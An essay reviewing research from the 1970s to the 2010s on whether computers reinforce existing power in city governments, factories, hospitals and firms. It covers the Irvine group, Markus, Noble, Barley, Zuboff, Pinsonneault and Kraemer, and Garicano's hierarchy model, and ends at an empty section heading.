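*Computers and Politics* (1982), by James Danziger, Dutton, Kling and Kraemer, brought the team's work together and made reinforcement the common theme of studies of several aspects of local government computing. Kraemer recalls that the four had already written many papers when they agreed on the theme and applied it to each analysis. This is a reasonable way to unify a book, but it means the chapters are not separate tests of a prediction made in advance. They also draw on the same project, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent teams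 would be.

Another objection to the hypothesis is that it can fit any outcome. If several officials gain from the computer, defenders can say that power in that city was already shared, and if nobody uses it, they can say that the people in charge had no need for it. Kraemer and Dutton left room for both explanations, since they allowed that the existing pattern of power might be pluralist and that officials might not use computers that did not help those in control.

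Kraemer and Dutton's treatment of the planners illustrates this danger. Planners gained influence as often as any other group, which is roughly what the technocratic theory predicts. Kraemer and Dutton pointed out that planners were far from having a monopoly on influence. They attributed the gains to the existing structure of influence, because federal grants and reporting requirements had already made planning more important. That may be true, but they needed a measure of the planners' earlier influence to show it. Without one, the same gains could mean that computers had helped a rising group of specialists become more powerful.

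City councils pose a similar problem. In a council-manager city the council has formal authority over the manager, so a council that loses influence to the manager looks like an incumbent losing power. But Kraemer and Dutton described the councils in such cities as less active and influential, and if managers were already dominant in practice, their gains count as reinforcement. A researcher who is free to choose between formal and practical power after seeing the result can always make it fit the hypothesis.

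The comparison by form of government tested a specific prediction, that mayors gain power where mayors govern and managers gain power where managers govern. Mayors could have gained mainly in manager-led cities, or managers could have gained equally under both forms. Either result would have contradicted the prediction, but Kraemer and Dutton found neither. The charge that the claim could not fail is therefore wrong about this prediction, although it is often right about the broader claim that computing serves whoever is in control.

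One of Kling's case studies shows how the prediction could have failed in a single place. Chattanooga, Tennessee, had a computer system for tracking welfare clients across many public and charitable agencies, so that the agencies could coordinate their services without losing track of anyone. King (2004), in *Rob Kling and the Irvine School*, reports that Kling found the system worked as intended, but social workers seldom used it. Coordination threatened the agencies' independence, which they could protect by ignoring the system.

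The computer system was designed to integrate Chattanooga's agencies, but they remained decentralized. If the agencies had been unable to refuse, the system might well have moved power to whoever coordinated them, and the reinforcement hypothesis would have been wrong about Chattanooga.

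## Struggles over new systems in factories, offices and hospitals, 1977 to 1990

The social workers in Chattanooga kept their agencies independent simply by not using a computer system. Surveys of cities could show which groups had gained influence, but researchers had to follow one system through an organization for years to see how people won or lost disputes over it. They did so in accounting departments, machine shops and hospitals, and several of their cases fit the reinforcement hypothesis poorly.

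### An accounting system that moved data to head office

In the late 1970s Lynne Markus reconstructed the history of a financial information system at the Golden Triangle Corporation, a chemical and energy company with sales of more than $3 billion. *Power, Politics and MIS Implementation* (Markus, 1980) describes that history in detail. "MIS" stands for management information system. Three years later, Markus published a well-known article with almost the same title.

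The accountants in each division of Golden Triangle answered to the head of that division. Accountants at headquarters could issue broad guidelines but had no authority over the divisional accountants, who recorded transactions however they liked and sent headquarters only summaries. The divisional accountants could therefore explain away unusual results before anyone outside the division saw them.

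Under the new system, they had to enter every transaction in a database that the corporate accountants controlled. A 24-digit code identified each transaction's type and source, and the computer produced the summaries. The corporate accountants could now examine any division's performance whenever they wanted.

The technology did not require this arrangement. In 1972 the corporate accountants had bought a software package that kept a separate database for each division, much as the company already did. Over the next two and a half years, their design team, which included no divisional accountants, replaced the divisional databases with a single corporate one. Employees told Markus that the head of corporate accounting wanted the system partly because all the figures from the chemical divisions came through a rival.

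The first division started using the system in January 1975, and all the major divisions had joined by the end of the year. Joining was officially voluntary, but a division that stayed out had to supply the same information by hand. One division also kept its old ledgers, which doubled its work, and insisted that the ledgers were right whenever the two sets of figures differed. This lasted two years, until someone took the ledgers away. An accountant in the first division complained in a 1977 memo of "a system that is running people rather than people utilizing the system".

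The divisional accountants lost control of the data behind the company's balance sheets and taxes. But their resistance limited the shift in power. They kept using their own system to calculate the profits on each product, work that corporate accounting had also hoped to take over.

Corporate accounting was a fairly new department with little authority, and it gained power because it controlled the system's design. The case therefore supports the idea that power follows control over computing decisions better than it supports the reinforcement hypothesis. A defender of that hypothesis could reply that headquarters had always been at the top of the company and was only making its authority effective. That reading is possible, but it treats the organization chart as better evidence of earlier power than who actually controlled the accounts.

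### Three explanations of resistance

In the 1983 article, Markus compared three explanations of why people resist a new system, which *The Legacy of "Power and Politics" in Disciplinary Discourse* (Hansen, Lyytinen and Markus, 2006) summarizes. In the people-determined theory, the cause is the users, who may dislike change or think in ways that do not suit the system. In the system-determined theory, the cause is bad design. In the interaction theory, neither is enough by itself, because the same feature can please one group and provoke another. Markus favoured a political version of the interaction theory, in which people resist when a system's design would take power away from them.

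Golden Triangle's system had enough faults to make the system-determined theory plausible. It broke down often, its reports were late, and a week could pass before an accountant learned that the computer had rejected a transaction. By March 1978 the company had moved the system to a larger computer and fixed most of these problems. A year later, the divisional accountants were still resisting it.

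The company also moved accountants in and out of the resisting divisions, which should have reduced the resistance if particular people were the cause. According to LibreTexts' *Positivist Case Research Exemplar*, resistance continued and in some cases grew. One of the system's designers, who had championed it while working in corporate accounting, began to resist it after moving to a division. The new job can explain this reversal, which is hard to attribute to the person or the software. The interaction theory fits the case best, but its political version is harder to confirm because divisional accountants also did all the data entry, and the designer may have come to dislike the extra work more than the loss of power.

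Markus's second case helps with this problem because two groups had the same system and both had to supply it with data. A manufacturer combined two plants into one division and built a production-planning system for them. The Athens plant cast machine parts, and the Capital City plant finished them. Athens had to scrap about 40% of its castings and often delivered late. Capital City could do little about the delays while Athens kept its progress to itself, but the new system would give Capital City that information.

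Capital City adopted the system enthusiastically. Athens had been invited to help design it but had shown little interest, and it kept planning with its own older system and let the data in the new one go out of date. Headquarters tried phone calls and an ultimatum. By the time it sent a troubleshooter in 1979, three of the four production controllers at Athens had already started using the new system, because orders had picked up and they could no longer keep the schedule in their heads.

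### Taking programming away from machinists

In factories, managers and workers disagreed about who should decide how a machine cut metal. In *Social choice in machine design*, Noble (1979) traced the automation of machine tools such as lathes and milling machines. Machinists had traditionally guided these tools with levers and handles, judging the work by sight, sound and touch.

After the Second World War, engineers developed two ways of automating machine tools. With record-playback, which General Electric and a few smaller firms built in 1946 and 1947, a machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded its movements on magnetic tape. Playing back the tape copied the machinist's skill and produced identical parts. Numerical control was meant to do without that skill. Programmers in an office turned the drawing of a part into a mathematical description of the cutting tool's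 path, and then into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions.

Industry chose numerical control, and Noble accepts that there were practical reasons. The US Air Force wanted complicated aircraft parts that required a tool to move along four or five axes, which record-playback could not do. Numerical control also promised bigger savings on labour and on the fixtures that hold and guide the work. The Air Force spent at least $62 million on it between 1949 and 1959. In 1955 it agreed to pay for more than 100 machines in its contractors' factories, when only one complete machine existed.

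Noble argues that managers also wanted control over their workers. General Electric began its automation project soon after the biggest strike in its history, which machinists had led. One person who saw a demonstration of record-playback said, "Give us something that will do what we say, not what we do." An engineer who had helped develop both technologies told Noble that record-playback left the machinist in charge of speeds and output, while numerical control gave that power to management.

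These recollections, made decades later, cannot show how much the desire for control mattered compared with the Air Force's money. Noble has better evidence about what managers did once they had the machines. He asked two managers at a Connecticut plant why the operators could not write the simpler programs. They raised several technical objections, and after Noble had answered them all, one manager said, "We don't want them to."

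Another company let its operators work without foremen or a punch clock, schedule their own parts and learn some programming. Absenteeism, staff turnover and scrap all fell, but management ended the experiment after a few years. The company said the union wanted to extend the scheme and its bonuses to other areas and plants, which would cost too much. A union official who had taken part thought the company was losing control over the workforce.

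Numerical control gave managers less power than they had hoped for. Tools wore down, castings varied and programs contained mistakes, so operators needed dials that let them override the programmed speed. They could also use the dials to slow down their work, and in some shops Noble found every dial set to 70% or 80%. Some managers responded by programming the machines to run at 130% of the intended speed, but a machine set to 70% would still run at only 91% of it. Others locked the dials, but found that the machines could not make good parts without adjustments.

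Many companies that had put unskilled people on the machines soon reversed that decision. Managers had taken over most of the programming, but they still depended on the operators for output.

### The economic objection to Noble's account

A simpler explanation is that numerical control was often the cheapest way to make a part. B. Kuttner, president of a small computer company in the tool and die business, argued this in a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books. Kuttner thought programmable machines made sense for batches of about 50 to 2,000 parts. Larger batches could justify a machine dedicated to that part, and skilled handwork was still profitable for smaller ones.

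Kuttner also said that about 90% of the machines were in job shops, small firms that make parts to order. In Kuttner's experience, the new technology worked there only when an experienced machinist ran it, planning the cutting as well as doing it. The owner of a ten-person shop has little need for a programming office to take control from the machinists.

The journalist James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's later book, replied by citing a 1983 industry survey. Plants with more than 100 employees had 60% of the numerically controlled equipment, which contradicts Kuttner's figure. But they also had 60% of all machine tools, so smaller plants were using numerical control roughly in proportion to their share of machines. This weakens Noble's suggestion that the technology's design largely reserved it for big firms. But prices had fallen by 1983, so the survey is weak evidence about the 1950s,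 when hardly anyone bought a machine without a subsidy.

The early British experience also suggests that managers' desire for control was not enough by itself to create a market for automated machine tools. Hamilton (1997) describes four British projects to build automatic controllers for machine tools in the mid-1950s. British managers presumably wanted control over their machinists too, but the expected market failed to appear, and the firms abandoned all the early projects.

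Costs and military needs can account for the spread of numerical control, but they do not explain why a manager would stop a willing operator from correcting a program. Managers' desire for control over the work explains that better. Dividing the work between operator and programmer was a separate decision from adopting the machines, and Kuttner's job shops often let operators correct programs.

Evidence on skills in manufacturing as a whole is mixed. *Automation and skill* (Adler, 1987) reviewed research from several countries and concluded that effective automation generally seemed to increase workers' skills. *Deskilling Among Manufacturing Production Workers* (Kunst, 2019) found substantial deskilling since the 1950s, as automation reduced the demand for skilled craftsmen. Both findings can be right if the remaining operators need more skill but fewer skilled jobs exist. A machinist who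 keeps a job and learns to program may gain influence in the shop while machinists as a group lose it.

### The same scanner in two hospitals

In a study published in 1986, Stephen Barley watched two hospitals start using identical CT scanners, which combine X-ray measurements into images of slices of the body. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret the images, had higher status than the technologists who operated the equipment, and held the formal authority. With older X-ray machines, radiologists also usually knew more than technologists about every part of the work that mattered to a diagnosis.

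The scanner upset this arrangement because few people understood the new machine. At the hospital that Barley called Suburban, the technologists knew much more about it than most of the radiologists. They sometimes had to explain what an image showed to the doctors who were supposed to be instructing them, which embarrassed both sides. According to *Institution and Action*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on the study, the radiologists eventually deferred to the technologists because they knew less. Many radiologists stayed away from the scanner, and the technologists made more of the routine decisions.

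At the other hospital, Urban, the technologists began with little experience. Radiologists gave them orders, reversed their decisions and sometimes took over the controls. The technologists gained some independence as they learned, but the radiologists still made more of the decisions than at Suburban.

Technologists gained some discretion in both departments, perhaps because any machine this unfamiliar would have helped whoever operated it. But they gained more at Suburban, and the scanner cannot explain that difference, because the departments were similar and their scanners were identical. The difference is evidence against technological determinism, the view that a technology itself dictates how people organize their work, although a weaker version, in which technology only influences how they do so, survives.

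The result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that new technology simply reinforces existing power. Radiologists were dominant in both hospitals before the scanners arrived, so they should have gained power or at least lost none. Instead, they gave up some routine decisions to their subordinates. Their earlier dominance was clear from their status and authority, so it is not inferred from the outcome.

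The shift was narrow, however. The technologists gained a say in how to carry out a scan, but the radiologists kept their monopoly on diagnosis, their higher pay and their legal authority. Two departments are too few to establish how often subordinates gain in this way. An advantage based on scarce knowledge may also disappear once the doctors catch up. In a follow-up paper, Barley argued that a new machine first changes people's tasks and skills, then their working relationships, and only later the organization's structure. On that account, technologists would keep their gains only if the new relationships became routine before their expertise stopped being scarce.

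### Information that could monitor or teach

Computerized machines also record the work people do with them. Shoshana Zuboff explored the consequences in *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), partly by studying paper mills. Operators who had judged pulp by its look and feel moved into control rooms, where they had to understand the process through figures on a screen. Zuboff used the word "informate" to describe how a system that automates a task also generates information about it that nobody had before.

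Managers can keep this information to themselves and use it to check on the operators, or they can share it so that operators learn how the whole process works and make decisions that managers used to make. Zuboff thought sharing it would be more productive, but she also thought managers often resisted doing so because their authority rested partly on knowing things their subordinates did not.

Zuboff's argument helps explain why better information might not reach the people who could use it best. A mill might run more efficiently if operators could see the cost of each adjustment, but those figures would also let them question their manager's decisions. The reinforcement hypothesis predicts that managers will usually choose monitoring over sharing information. Zuboff treated this as a real choice, though one that existing authority made harder.

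### How access, expertise and resistance decide the outcome

Reviews of the wider research found no consistent direction either. Daniel Robey examined conflicting results in 1977 and returned to the question in 1981. He found computers in both centralized and decentralized organizations, and no general tendency for them to turn one into the other. In their 1984 review, Attewell and Rule found the evidence on jobs and skills just as mixed.

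Markus thought that earlier researchers, who compared the distribution of power before and after a computer arrived, had overlooked the distribution built into the system's design. Two companies can both "computerize" while one gives a database to headquarters and the other to its divisions. Even a good description of the design would not be enough to predict the outcome, because people may refuse to use the system as its designers intended.

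Markus expected control over data to matter more than access to it. A department that receives more reports may still lose power if someone else now decides what the reports contain. Access matters most where it breaks a monopoly on information, as it did when Capital City could finally see what Athens was producing. People also lose power when a system exposes their performance to others. They are likely to resist less if the information goes to a superior, whose right to it they accept, than if it goes to a rival department.

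Expertise gives power to people who lack formal authority, but only while others need it and cannot easily get it elsewhere. The machinists were more secure in this respect than the hospital technologists. Managers had been trying to write down the machinists' skills since the days of Frederick Taylor, the founder of scientific management, but the machines still could not run without them.

Resistance similarly depends on how much the employer needs the workers. The divisional accountants could keep two sets of books because the company still needed them to enter the data, and the machinists could slow production because managers needed finished parts. Workers have much less leverage if their employer can easily replace them or a system can do their work without their help. Ignoring a system protects only the existing arrangement, so to gain something new from it, people usually need a say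 in its design or in the rules for its use.

Noble compared a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, with a General Electric plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, that had about as many employees, made similar products and used the same types of machine. By then, operators could edit a program at the machine, but at Lynn only supervisors and programmers were allowed to. If a program failed on the night shift there, the machine might stand idle until morning.

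At Kongsberg, the operators learned programming and routinely changed the order of operations, and sometimes the structure of a whole program. A programmer checked the corrected version before it went into the library. Noble considered the plant unusual even for Norway. Its workers had a powerful union and formal agreements that gave them a say over new technology. They also had a shop steward whose job was to examine every proposed system for features that would let managers monitor individuals, and who found such features in all of them.

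## Middle managers, personal computers and online government, 1985 to 2006

By the late 1980s middle managers looked like the group with the most to lose from computers. Leavitt and Whisler had forecast thirty years earlier that most of them would be reduced to routine work. A 1988 article in *Business Week* estimated that almost a third of American middle-management jobs, or about two million, had already disappeared.

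The research behind such claims was contradictory. Pinsonneault and Kraemer found sixteen studies, of which seven suggested that computers reduce the number of middle managers and nine that they increase it. Brynjolfsson, Malone and Gurbaxani, for example, looked at American industries between 1975 and 1985 and found that the number of managers tended to fall where investment in information technology rose. Pfeffer and Leblebici studied 38 small manufacturers and found more departments and more levels of hierarchy in the computerized ones. Pinsonneault and Kraemer thought the studies showing an increase were mostly more systematic, but they doubted that counting the studies on each side could settle the question.

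### Two conditions that decide the effect

They proposed that the effect depends partly on what middle managers do. A computer can take over much of the work of a manager who collects figures and passes them to superiors, but it can do little for one who spends the day settling disputes and judging unusual cases, beyond freeing some time for more of that work.

The other condition is who controls computing decisions. Top managers have reasons to replace middle managers with computers, because it saves money and because subordinates can withhold or distort the information they send up. Middle managers have reasons to use computers to expand their units, because their pay and standing depend partly on unit size and a computer project can bring them staff and equipment. A 1976 study of 110 New Jersey manufacturers, by Peter Blau and colleagues, had already found a pattern consistent with this.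 Decisions tended to be decentralized where computers were in the plants and divisions, and centralized where they were at head office.

Combining the two conditions gives four predictions for the number of middle managers.

| | Top managers control computing | Middle managers control computing |
|---|---|---|
| Other decisions are centralized, so middle managers' work is mostly routine | Large decrease | Small increase |
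| Other decisions are decentralized, so middle managers' work is mostly judgement | Small decrease, perhaps only relative to a growing workforce | Large increase |

In the table's two mixed cases, the advantage goes to whoever controls computing. Pinsonneault and Kraemer based this ranking on the 42-city study, which is weak support.

They also reported a survey of 224 city governments, which Joey George completed in 1986. Cities with more sophisticated systems tended to leave more decisions to lower levels. Klatzky had explained a similar pattern by superiors handing work down, but George thought that lower managers, freed from routine work, were taking authority on their own initiative. A questionnaire filled in by the city manager and the computing manager could hardly show which had happened.

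Pinsonneault and Kraemer ran their own first test at a natural gas distributor they called Energy Inc., where top managers controlled both computing and most other decisions. Regulation gave the company a near-monopoly until 1986. Competitors then entered the market, and the company's profits fell. Between 1988 and 1991 it cut its middle managers from 173 to 155, while its total workforce grew from 1,318 to 1,397. One new system gave the head of operations direct access to gas appliance manufacturing data that a section of middle managers had handled. Two years later the company laid those managers off.

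Most of the programs that made the cuts possible were running before 1986. Top managers had the same control over computing then but had not used it to get rid of anyone. That control may therefore have enabled them to cut middle management, but they seem to have done so because of competition. The case covers only one of the four predictions, and some of the 18 jobs might have gone even without computers.

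### The survey of 155 cities

In a later, larger test, *Middle Management Downsizing*, Pinsonneault and Kraemer (1997) surveyed 155 city governments and measured how centralized each one's decisions were, both about computing and in general. More computing was associated with fewer middle managers in centralized cities and more in decentralized ones. This could explain why earlier researchers had disagreed. A study of mostly one kind of city would report a clear effect in one direction, while a study of both kinds could find no average effect because the opposite effects would cancel out.

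The result favours the reinforcement hypothesis over the forecast that middle managers lose everywhere, since the same technology went with opposite outcomes depending on who was in charge. Whether control over computing was responsible is less clear. Pinsonneault and Kraemer concluded that it was fundamental, along with the work middle managers did. But Kraemer and Dedrick (1997), in *Computing and Public Organizations*, summarize the study as showing that the outcome depended on whether the centralization of computing decisions matched that of organizational decisions. Where top managers controlled both, they used computers to replace middle managers, and where middle managers controlled both, they used computers to protect or increase their numbers. In such cities nobody can tell whether the winners succeeded because they controlled the computers or because they already had power.

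A survey of this kind also does not show what caused what, because a city manager who wants a smaller hierarchy may buy computers and cut jobs at the same time. The number of middle managers is an imperfect measure of their power, since a city may employ fewer of them and give each one more to decide.

### Two California cities, 1985 to 1995

Following the same organizations for years can help with the question of timing. Pinsonneault and Kraemer (2002), in *Exploring the Role of Information Technology in Organizational Downsizing*, studied two medium-sized California cities, which they called New City and Old City, over ten years. They used 73 interviews and the cities' annual budgets and computing plans. Both cities had a professional city manager, to whom the head of computing reported.

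New City invested heavily in computers. By 1995 it had one personal computer for every employee, and its main systems shared data. Old City had one for every three employees. It had contracted out most of its computing in 1984 to save money, and its managers could wait weeks for figures on their own budgets.

For the first five years, revenue and staff grew in both cities. Then a recession cut annual sales tax revenue by about 20% in New City and 35% in Old City, and the state took away about $5 million a year from each. Both cities began to reduce their staff.

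| | New City 1985 | New City 1990 | New City 1995 | Old City 1985 | Old City 1990 | Old City 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications in use, from a list of 187 | 105 | 128 | 138 | 91 | 96 | 102 |
| Middle managers | 88 | 113 | 69 | 88 | 94 | 71 |
| Operations employees | 506 | 674 | 490 | 593 | 703 | 636 |

The timing counts against the idea that computers themselves drove out middle managers. New City added 23 computer applications and 25 middle managers between 1985 and 1990. Over the next five years, when it was short of money, it added only ten applications and cut 44 middle managers.

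Computers did make particular cuts easier in New City. A new budget system let department heads see their own accounts and let the city manager watch everyone's spending continuously, which removed the need for two positions. A mapping system scheduled street repairs and sent work orders to the right crews, work that middle managers in three departments had coordinated by hand. The city merged the three departments and reduced their middle managers from 58 to 31. In Old City, a senior official told the researchers that "IT had nothing to do with the city's downsizing". For instance, the city had bought hand-held computers for reading water meters but still employed four meter readers.

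Pinsonneault and Kraemer concluded that budget pressure triggered the job cuts and that computers helped New City make them more efficiently. The staffing figures support the efficiency claim. In 1985 both cities had a little over seven employees per thousand residents. Ten years later New City had about 4.5 and Old City 5.9. But New City's population had grown twice as fast, and its hiring may have fallen behind that growth.

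The figures give much less support to the idea that computers caused middle managers in particular to be cut. Between 1990 and 1995, New City lost 39% of its middle managers and 27% of its operations employees, while Old City lost 24% and 10%. Middle managers had heavier losses than operations employees by a similar margin in both cities, including the one where computers had supposedly played no part. Over the whole decade, the number of middle managers fell by about a fifth in each city.

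Because the city manager controlled computing in both cases, the study cannot test whether that control made a difference. A useful comparison would have been a city under the same budget pressure where departments ran their own systems.

New City's manager said the computerized budget system had supplied figures for negotiating with departments, and that introducing it had also sent staff the message "You could be next." The manager seems to have gained influence over the departments. But a professional manager already ran the city, so this gain fits the prediction that top managers always win as well as it fits reinforcement.

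### What personal computers changed in city hall

A mainframe needed a central staff, which decided whose program to write first. A department with its own personal computers could buy packaged software and analyse its own records without asking that staff. Many people therefore expected both information and decision-making to spread through the organization. In *The Impact of Information Technology on City Government in the United States*, Kraemer, Dedrick and King (1995) estimate that the 6,000 largest city governments had 20,000 personal computers in 1987 and 440,000 in 1993.

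Personal computers spread much faster than authority did. Kraemer and Dedrick cite George and King (1991) for the conclusion that computing itself neither centralizes nor decentralizes decisions, but usually strengthens the tendency already present. According to Kraemer and King, city employees used personal computers mostly for word processing and similar local tasks. For the government's main work, the computers served largely as terminals for a central system that still held the data. Kraemer and King add that decentralized governments had already found ways to decentralize their mainframes without waiting for smaller machines.

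*Mainframe and PC Computing in American Cities* (Norris and Kraemer, 1996) used a 1993 survey to compare cities that had a central computer system with cities that had only personal computers. The cities with central systems had automated more of their work, and more of their staff used computers. Cities with only personal computers reported slightly fewer problems, but they relied on outside contractors or on the one employee who happened to be good with computers. These findings concern how well the two arrangements worked, not who had more say in city hall. The two groups of cities may also have differed in size and money.

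Danziger and colleagues asked 1,846 computer users in 46 cities to rate the service they received. Those who depended on a central computing unit gave almost the same ratings as those with a unit in their own department. Kraemer and Dedrick report that if quality was the same, the long argument over where to put the computers was probably about political control. By the mid-1990s, some governments were moving back towards central management because their departments had bought incompatible machines.

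Networks raised similar hopes in companies. *The Centrality of Organizations in the Computerization of Society* (Kling, 1996) presents two accounts of Lotus Notes, a program for sharing messages and documents between offices. David Kirkpatrick, a *Fortune* journalist, wrote that such software "spreads power far more widely than before" and upsets the people at the top. Wanda Orlikowski, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, watched a consulting firm introduce it and found nearly the reverse. The partners, who owned the firm and had secure jobs, were among the most willing to learn it. The junior consultants were competing for a few partnerships and had to look uniquely knowledgeable, so they saw little reason to share their expertise.

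Orlikowski's study covers one firm in the first months after the software arrived, and the juniors might have changed their minds later. Still, it identifies an obstacle that cheaper computers do not remove, because a network that lets employees share what they know does not change whom the firm promotes.

The evidence on personal computers was mixed. Kraemer and colleagues thought that departments that developed their own uses for the computers had become more independent of the city manager. But the departments' records also made it easier for the manager to monitor them. Both can happen at once, as with the financial systems that gave both department heads and their superiors more control. Nobody seems to have measured which effect was larger.

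Kraemer and colleagues took a 1988 study by Judith Innes as a more serious challenge to their earlier conclusions. Innes examined environmental impact assessments and federal community development grants, which both required local agencies to collect data. Officials seldom used the data directly to make decisions. But the requirement influenced what counted as a good argument, and people outside the agencies could use the figures to raise issues the agencies had left alone. Kraemer and colleagues concluded that computing might reinforce existing power inside an organization while electronic data helped newcomers influence it from outside. In Innes's cases, much of that outside influence came from the rules requiring data collection, and the agencies could not simply choose to keep the subject closed.

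### Government on the internet

Unlike most earlier government systems, the internet reached the public directly. Jane Fountain, who studied American federal agencies, at first expected it to overwhelm their structures and bring rapid change. But Kraemer and King quote her as concluding that even the most innovative uses mostly affected the surface of an agency's operations, and that officials accepted them because they "leave the deep structure of political relationships intact". Her conclusion is better evidence for reinforcement than the Irvine group's, because she had expected upheaval, while the group had been defending the idea of reinforcement for twenty years. However, Fountain was describing the internet's first decade in government. Around 2000, about four-fifths of American cities and counties had a website, but only about 2% let people pay a tax, bill or parking ticket on it.

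Santa Monica, California, set up a more ambitious system, the Public Electronic Network. From home, work or computers in public places, residents could get information, send electronic mail and hold online discussions with one another and the city government. William Dutton and Kendall Guthrie concluded that the network reinforced the values of a liberal community that already supported citizen participation. Kraemer and King count the case as support for their argument because the city used the technology to pursue what it already believed in.

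This case counts as reinforcement only if one stretches the hypothesis to treat the whole community as the incumbent. If residents gained a new way to press their officials, some influence may have moved away from the people in office. A city government can also give up some control because it thinks it should, whereas reinforcement is usually explained by self-interest. It is doubtful, though, how much influence residents gained. Kraemer and colleagues warned that the network's many problems should make enthusiasts for electronic democracy cautious.

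Åke Grönlund's 2003 study of four Swedish municipalities is easier to interpret because he considered who set the agenda. The municipalities used the internet to communicate more directly with citizens, but politicians chose the topics. Grönlund concluded that the projects strengthened the position of politicians more than that of citizens.

### Four claims about reform

In their 2003 review, Kraemer and King assessed four common claims about computers and administrative reform. They published a later version of the argument in 2006.

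| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Computers can reform government agencies and their relations with the outside world | They help where people already expect a reform, but they do not cause it |
| Computers can change an organization's structure | They have changed it little and usually reinforce it |
| Properly used, computers benefit managers, staff and citizens alike | The main benefits go to the functions that the dominant coalition favours |
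| The benefits fall short because managers don't understand the technology or won't use it | Managers understand it well where their own interests are involved, and push it hard |

The first verdict rests partly on failed attempts to make separate welfare agencies work together by linking their records, as in Chattanooga. New accounting systems were more successful, often forcing reluctant finance directors and department heads to reveal practices that fell short of professional standards. Kraemer and King discount this because reformers had wanted central budgeting since the early twentieth century. It deserves more weight when the question is power. If a department could no longer hide its practices, it lost some power, even though the reform was an old idea.

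A finding of no reform does not rule out a shift in power. Reform here meant a fundamental change in an organization's form, which proponents usually expected to come quickly. A city can keep the same departments and organization chart while influence moves steadily from one office to another.

The second and third verdicts are also hard to reconcile. Under the third, Kraemer and King list middle managers, technical specialists, clerical staff and ordinary citizens among those who were not the main beneficiaries. Under the second, they report that middle managers who control computing use it to increase their own numbers. The two verdicts are consistent only if middle managers belong to the dominant coalition in some governments and not in others.

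The fourth verdict gives a reason to doubt that better training would make computers more democratic. A manager may know that a system could give subordinates or citizens more say and still prefer one that produces better budget reports. On this view, computers failed to spread power because of the goals of the people who bought them.

Kraemer and King acknowledged that nearly all their evidence came from the United States and that much of it dated from the 1960s to the 1980s, before most people had heard of the internet. They were struck by how little systematic research on the effects of computing in government had been done since. They argued that the older results should still apply because the studies had tracked changes in specific tasks rather than the quirks of particular machines. That argument is reasonable for a payroll or budget system that does the same job on newer equipment,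 but weaker for technology that lets an agency do something it could not do before.

They also accepted that computers had helped bring upheaval to business, where newcomers such as Dell had forced older firms to change. They explained that markets can destroy a company that fails to adapt, while nobody can let a government collapse in the same way. A government's leaders therefore face less pressure to accept changes they dislike. The budget crisis in the two California cities shows that governments can face outside pressure too, but there the people in charge responded by cutting jobs and stayed in charge.

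### How little of the research concerned who gets what

A 2002 review by Danziger and Kim Andersen indicates how much evidence existed. They went through more than 1,000 issues of research journals from 1987 to 2000 and collected 230 findings on how information technology affected the public sector. Almost half concerned capabilities, meaning what public agencies were able to do, and more than a quarter concerned how political actors dealt with one another. The remaining 60 or so covered people's attitudes and the distribution of values, the category closest to the question of who gets what.

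The positive findings were mostly about efficiency and more rational decisions. Negative findings were more common for effects on people, such as citizens who lost privacy or employees who lost discretion or satisfaction in their work. This is roughly what we would expect if computers mainly served the organizations that bought them. But counting findings gives a minor case study the same weight as a large survey, and most of the studies were case studies.

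Danziger and Andersen's review also qualifies one of Kraemer and King's concessions. Nearly half of the studies it covered came from outside the United States, so research from elsewhere did exist, but most of it addressed other questions. Some of the findings on how political actors dealt with one another may bear on influence, although a change in who talks to whom is very different from a change in who prevails.

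*Fads and Facts of E-Government* applied the same categories to 55 studies published between 2003 and 2009. Most of the effects those studies reported were again changes in what agencies could do.

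## Corporate computing inside firms and between them, 1990 to 2022

Researchers who studied city halls and factories had mostly asked who controlled the computers. Economists who turned to private companies around 2000 studied hundreds or thousands of firms at a time and asked instead what the computers made cheaper. They could also examine whether computers protect an established organization from newcomers, a question that hardly arises in government.

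### Why cheaper knowledge and cheaper communication have opposite effects

*The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) uses the jobs of ambassador and nurse to introduce a theory of how technology moves decisions up or down a hierarchy. A century ago, an ambassador could decide questions of war and peace because consulting the government at home took too long. Once communication became easy, ministers made those decisions themselves and ambassadors became spokespeople. Computers have moved decisions down to nurses by giving them the knowledge to diagnose many complaints that used to need a doctor.

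The theory comes from a model that the economist Luis Garicano published in 2000 and others have since applied to AI. Workers in the model face problems, some common and some rare. A worker can learn to solve a problem, which costs money, or pass it to a manager who knows the answer, which uses the manager's time. Learning is most worthwhile for problems that come up often, so workers learn to solve the common ones and managers handle the rare ones.

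The company has to decide how much each worker should learn. Let *z* be the share of all kinds of problem that a worker can solve, starting with the commonest, and let *F*(*z*) be the share of actual problems that those kinds account for. The cost per worker, leaving aside the worker's wage, is

cost = *a* × *z* + *h* × *m* × (1 − *F*(*z*))

where *a* is the cost of teaching a worker every kind of problem, *m* is the cost of employing and training a manager, and *h* is the fraction of a manager's time that one worker would use up by asking about everything. The company keeps teaching workers until learning one more kind of problem would cost more than asking about it.

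Suppose *a* is $40,000 a year, *m* is $100,000, *h* is one half and *F*(*z*) = 1 − (1 − *z*)². The most common 20% of kinds then account for 36% of problems, and the most common 60% account for 84%. The total cost is lowest when workers learn the most common 60% of kinds. Teaching costs $24,000 per worker and managers' help costs $8,000, for a total of $32,000, compared with $40,000 if workers learned everything and $50,000 if they asked about everything. The table shows the effect of halving one of the two costs.

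| | Kinds of problem a worker learns | Problems a worker solves alone | Workers per manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 84% | 12.5 |
| Teaching a worker costs half as much | 80% | 96% | 50 |
| Answering a question takes half as long | 20% | 36% | 6.25 |

Workers make more decisions themselves when knowledge is easier to acquire, and refer more of them to managers when communication is easier. The effect of easier communication on the span of control is less certain. In the example, managers answer each question twice as fast but receive four times as many, so each can supervise fewer workers. With a different mix of common and rare problems, the span could widen.

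Zannetos and Sertel had similarly argued in 1970 that a computer's effect would depend on why a company had delegated decisions. Garicano's version is more exact, but it assumes that the company only looks for the cheapest way to solve its problems and that nobody in it wants power. It therefore leaves out motives like that of the Connecticut manager who admitted to Noble that he did not want machine operators to write programs, whatever their ability.

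### A test in 950 manufacturing firms

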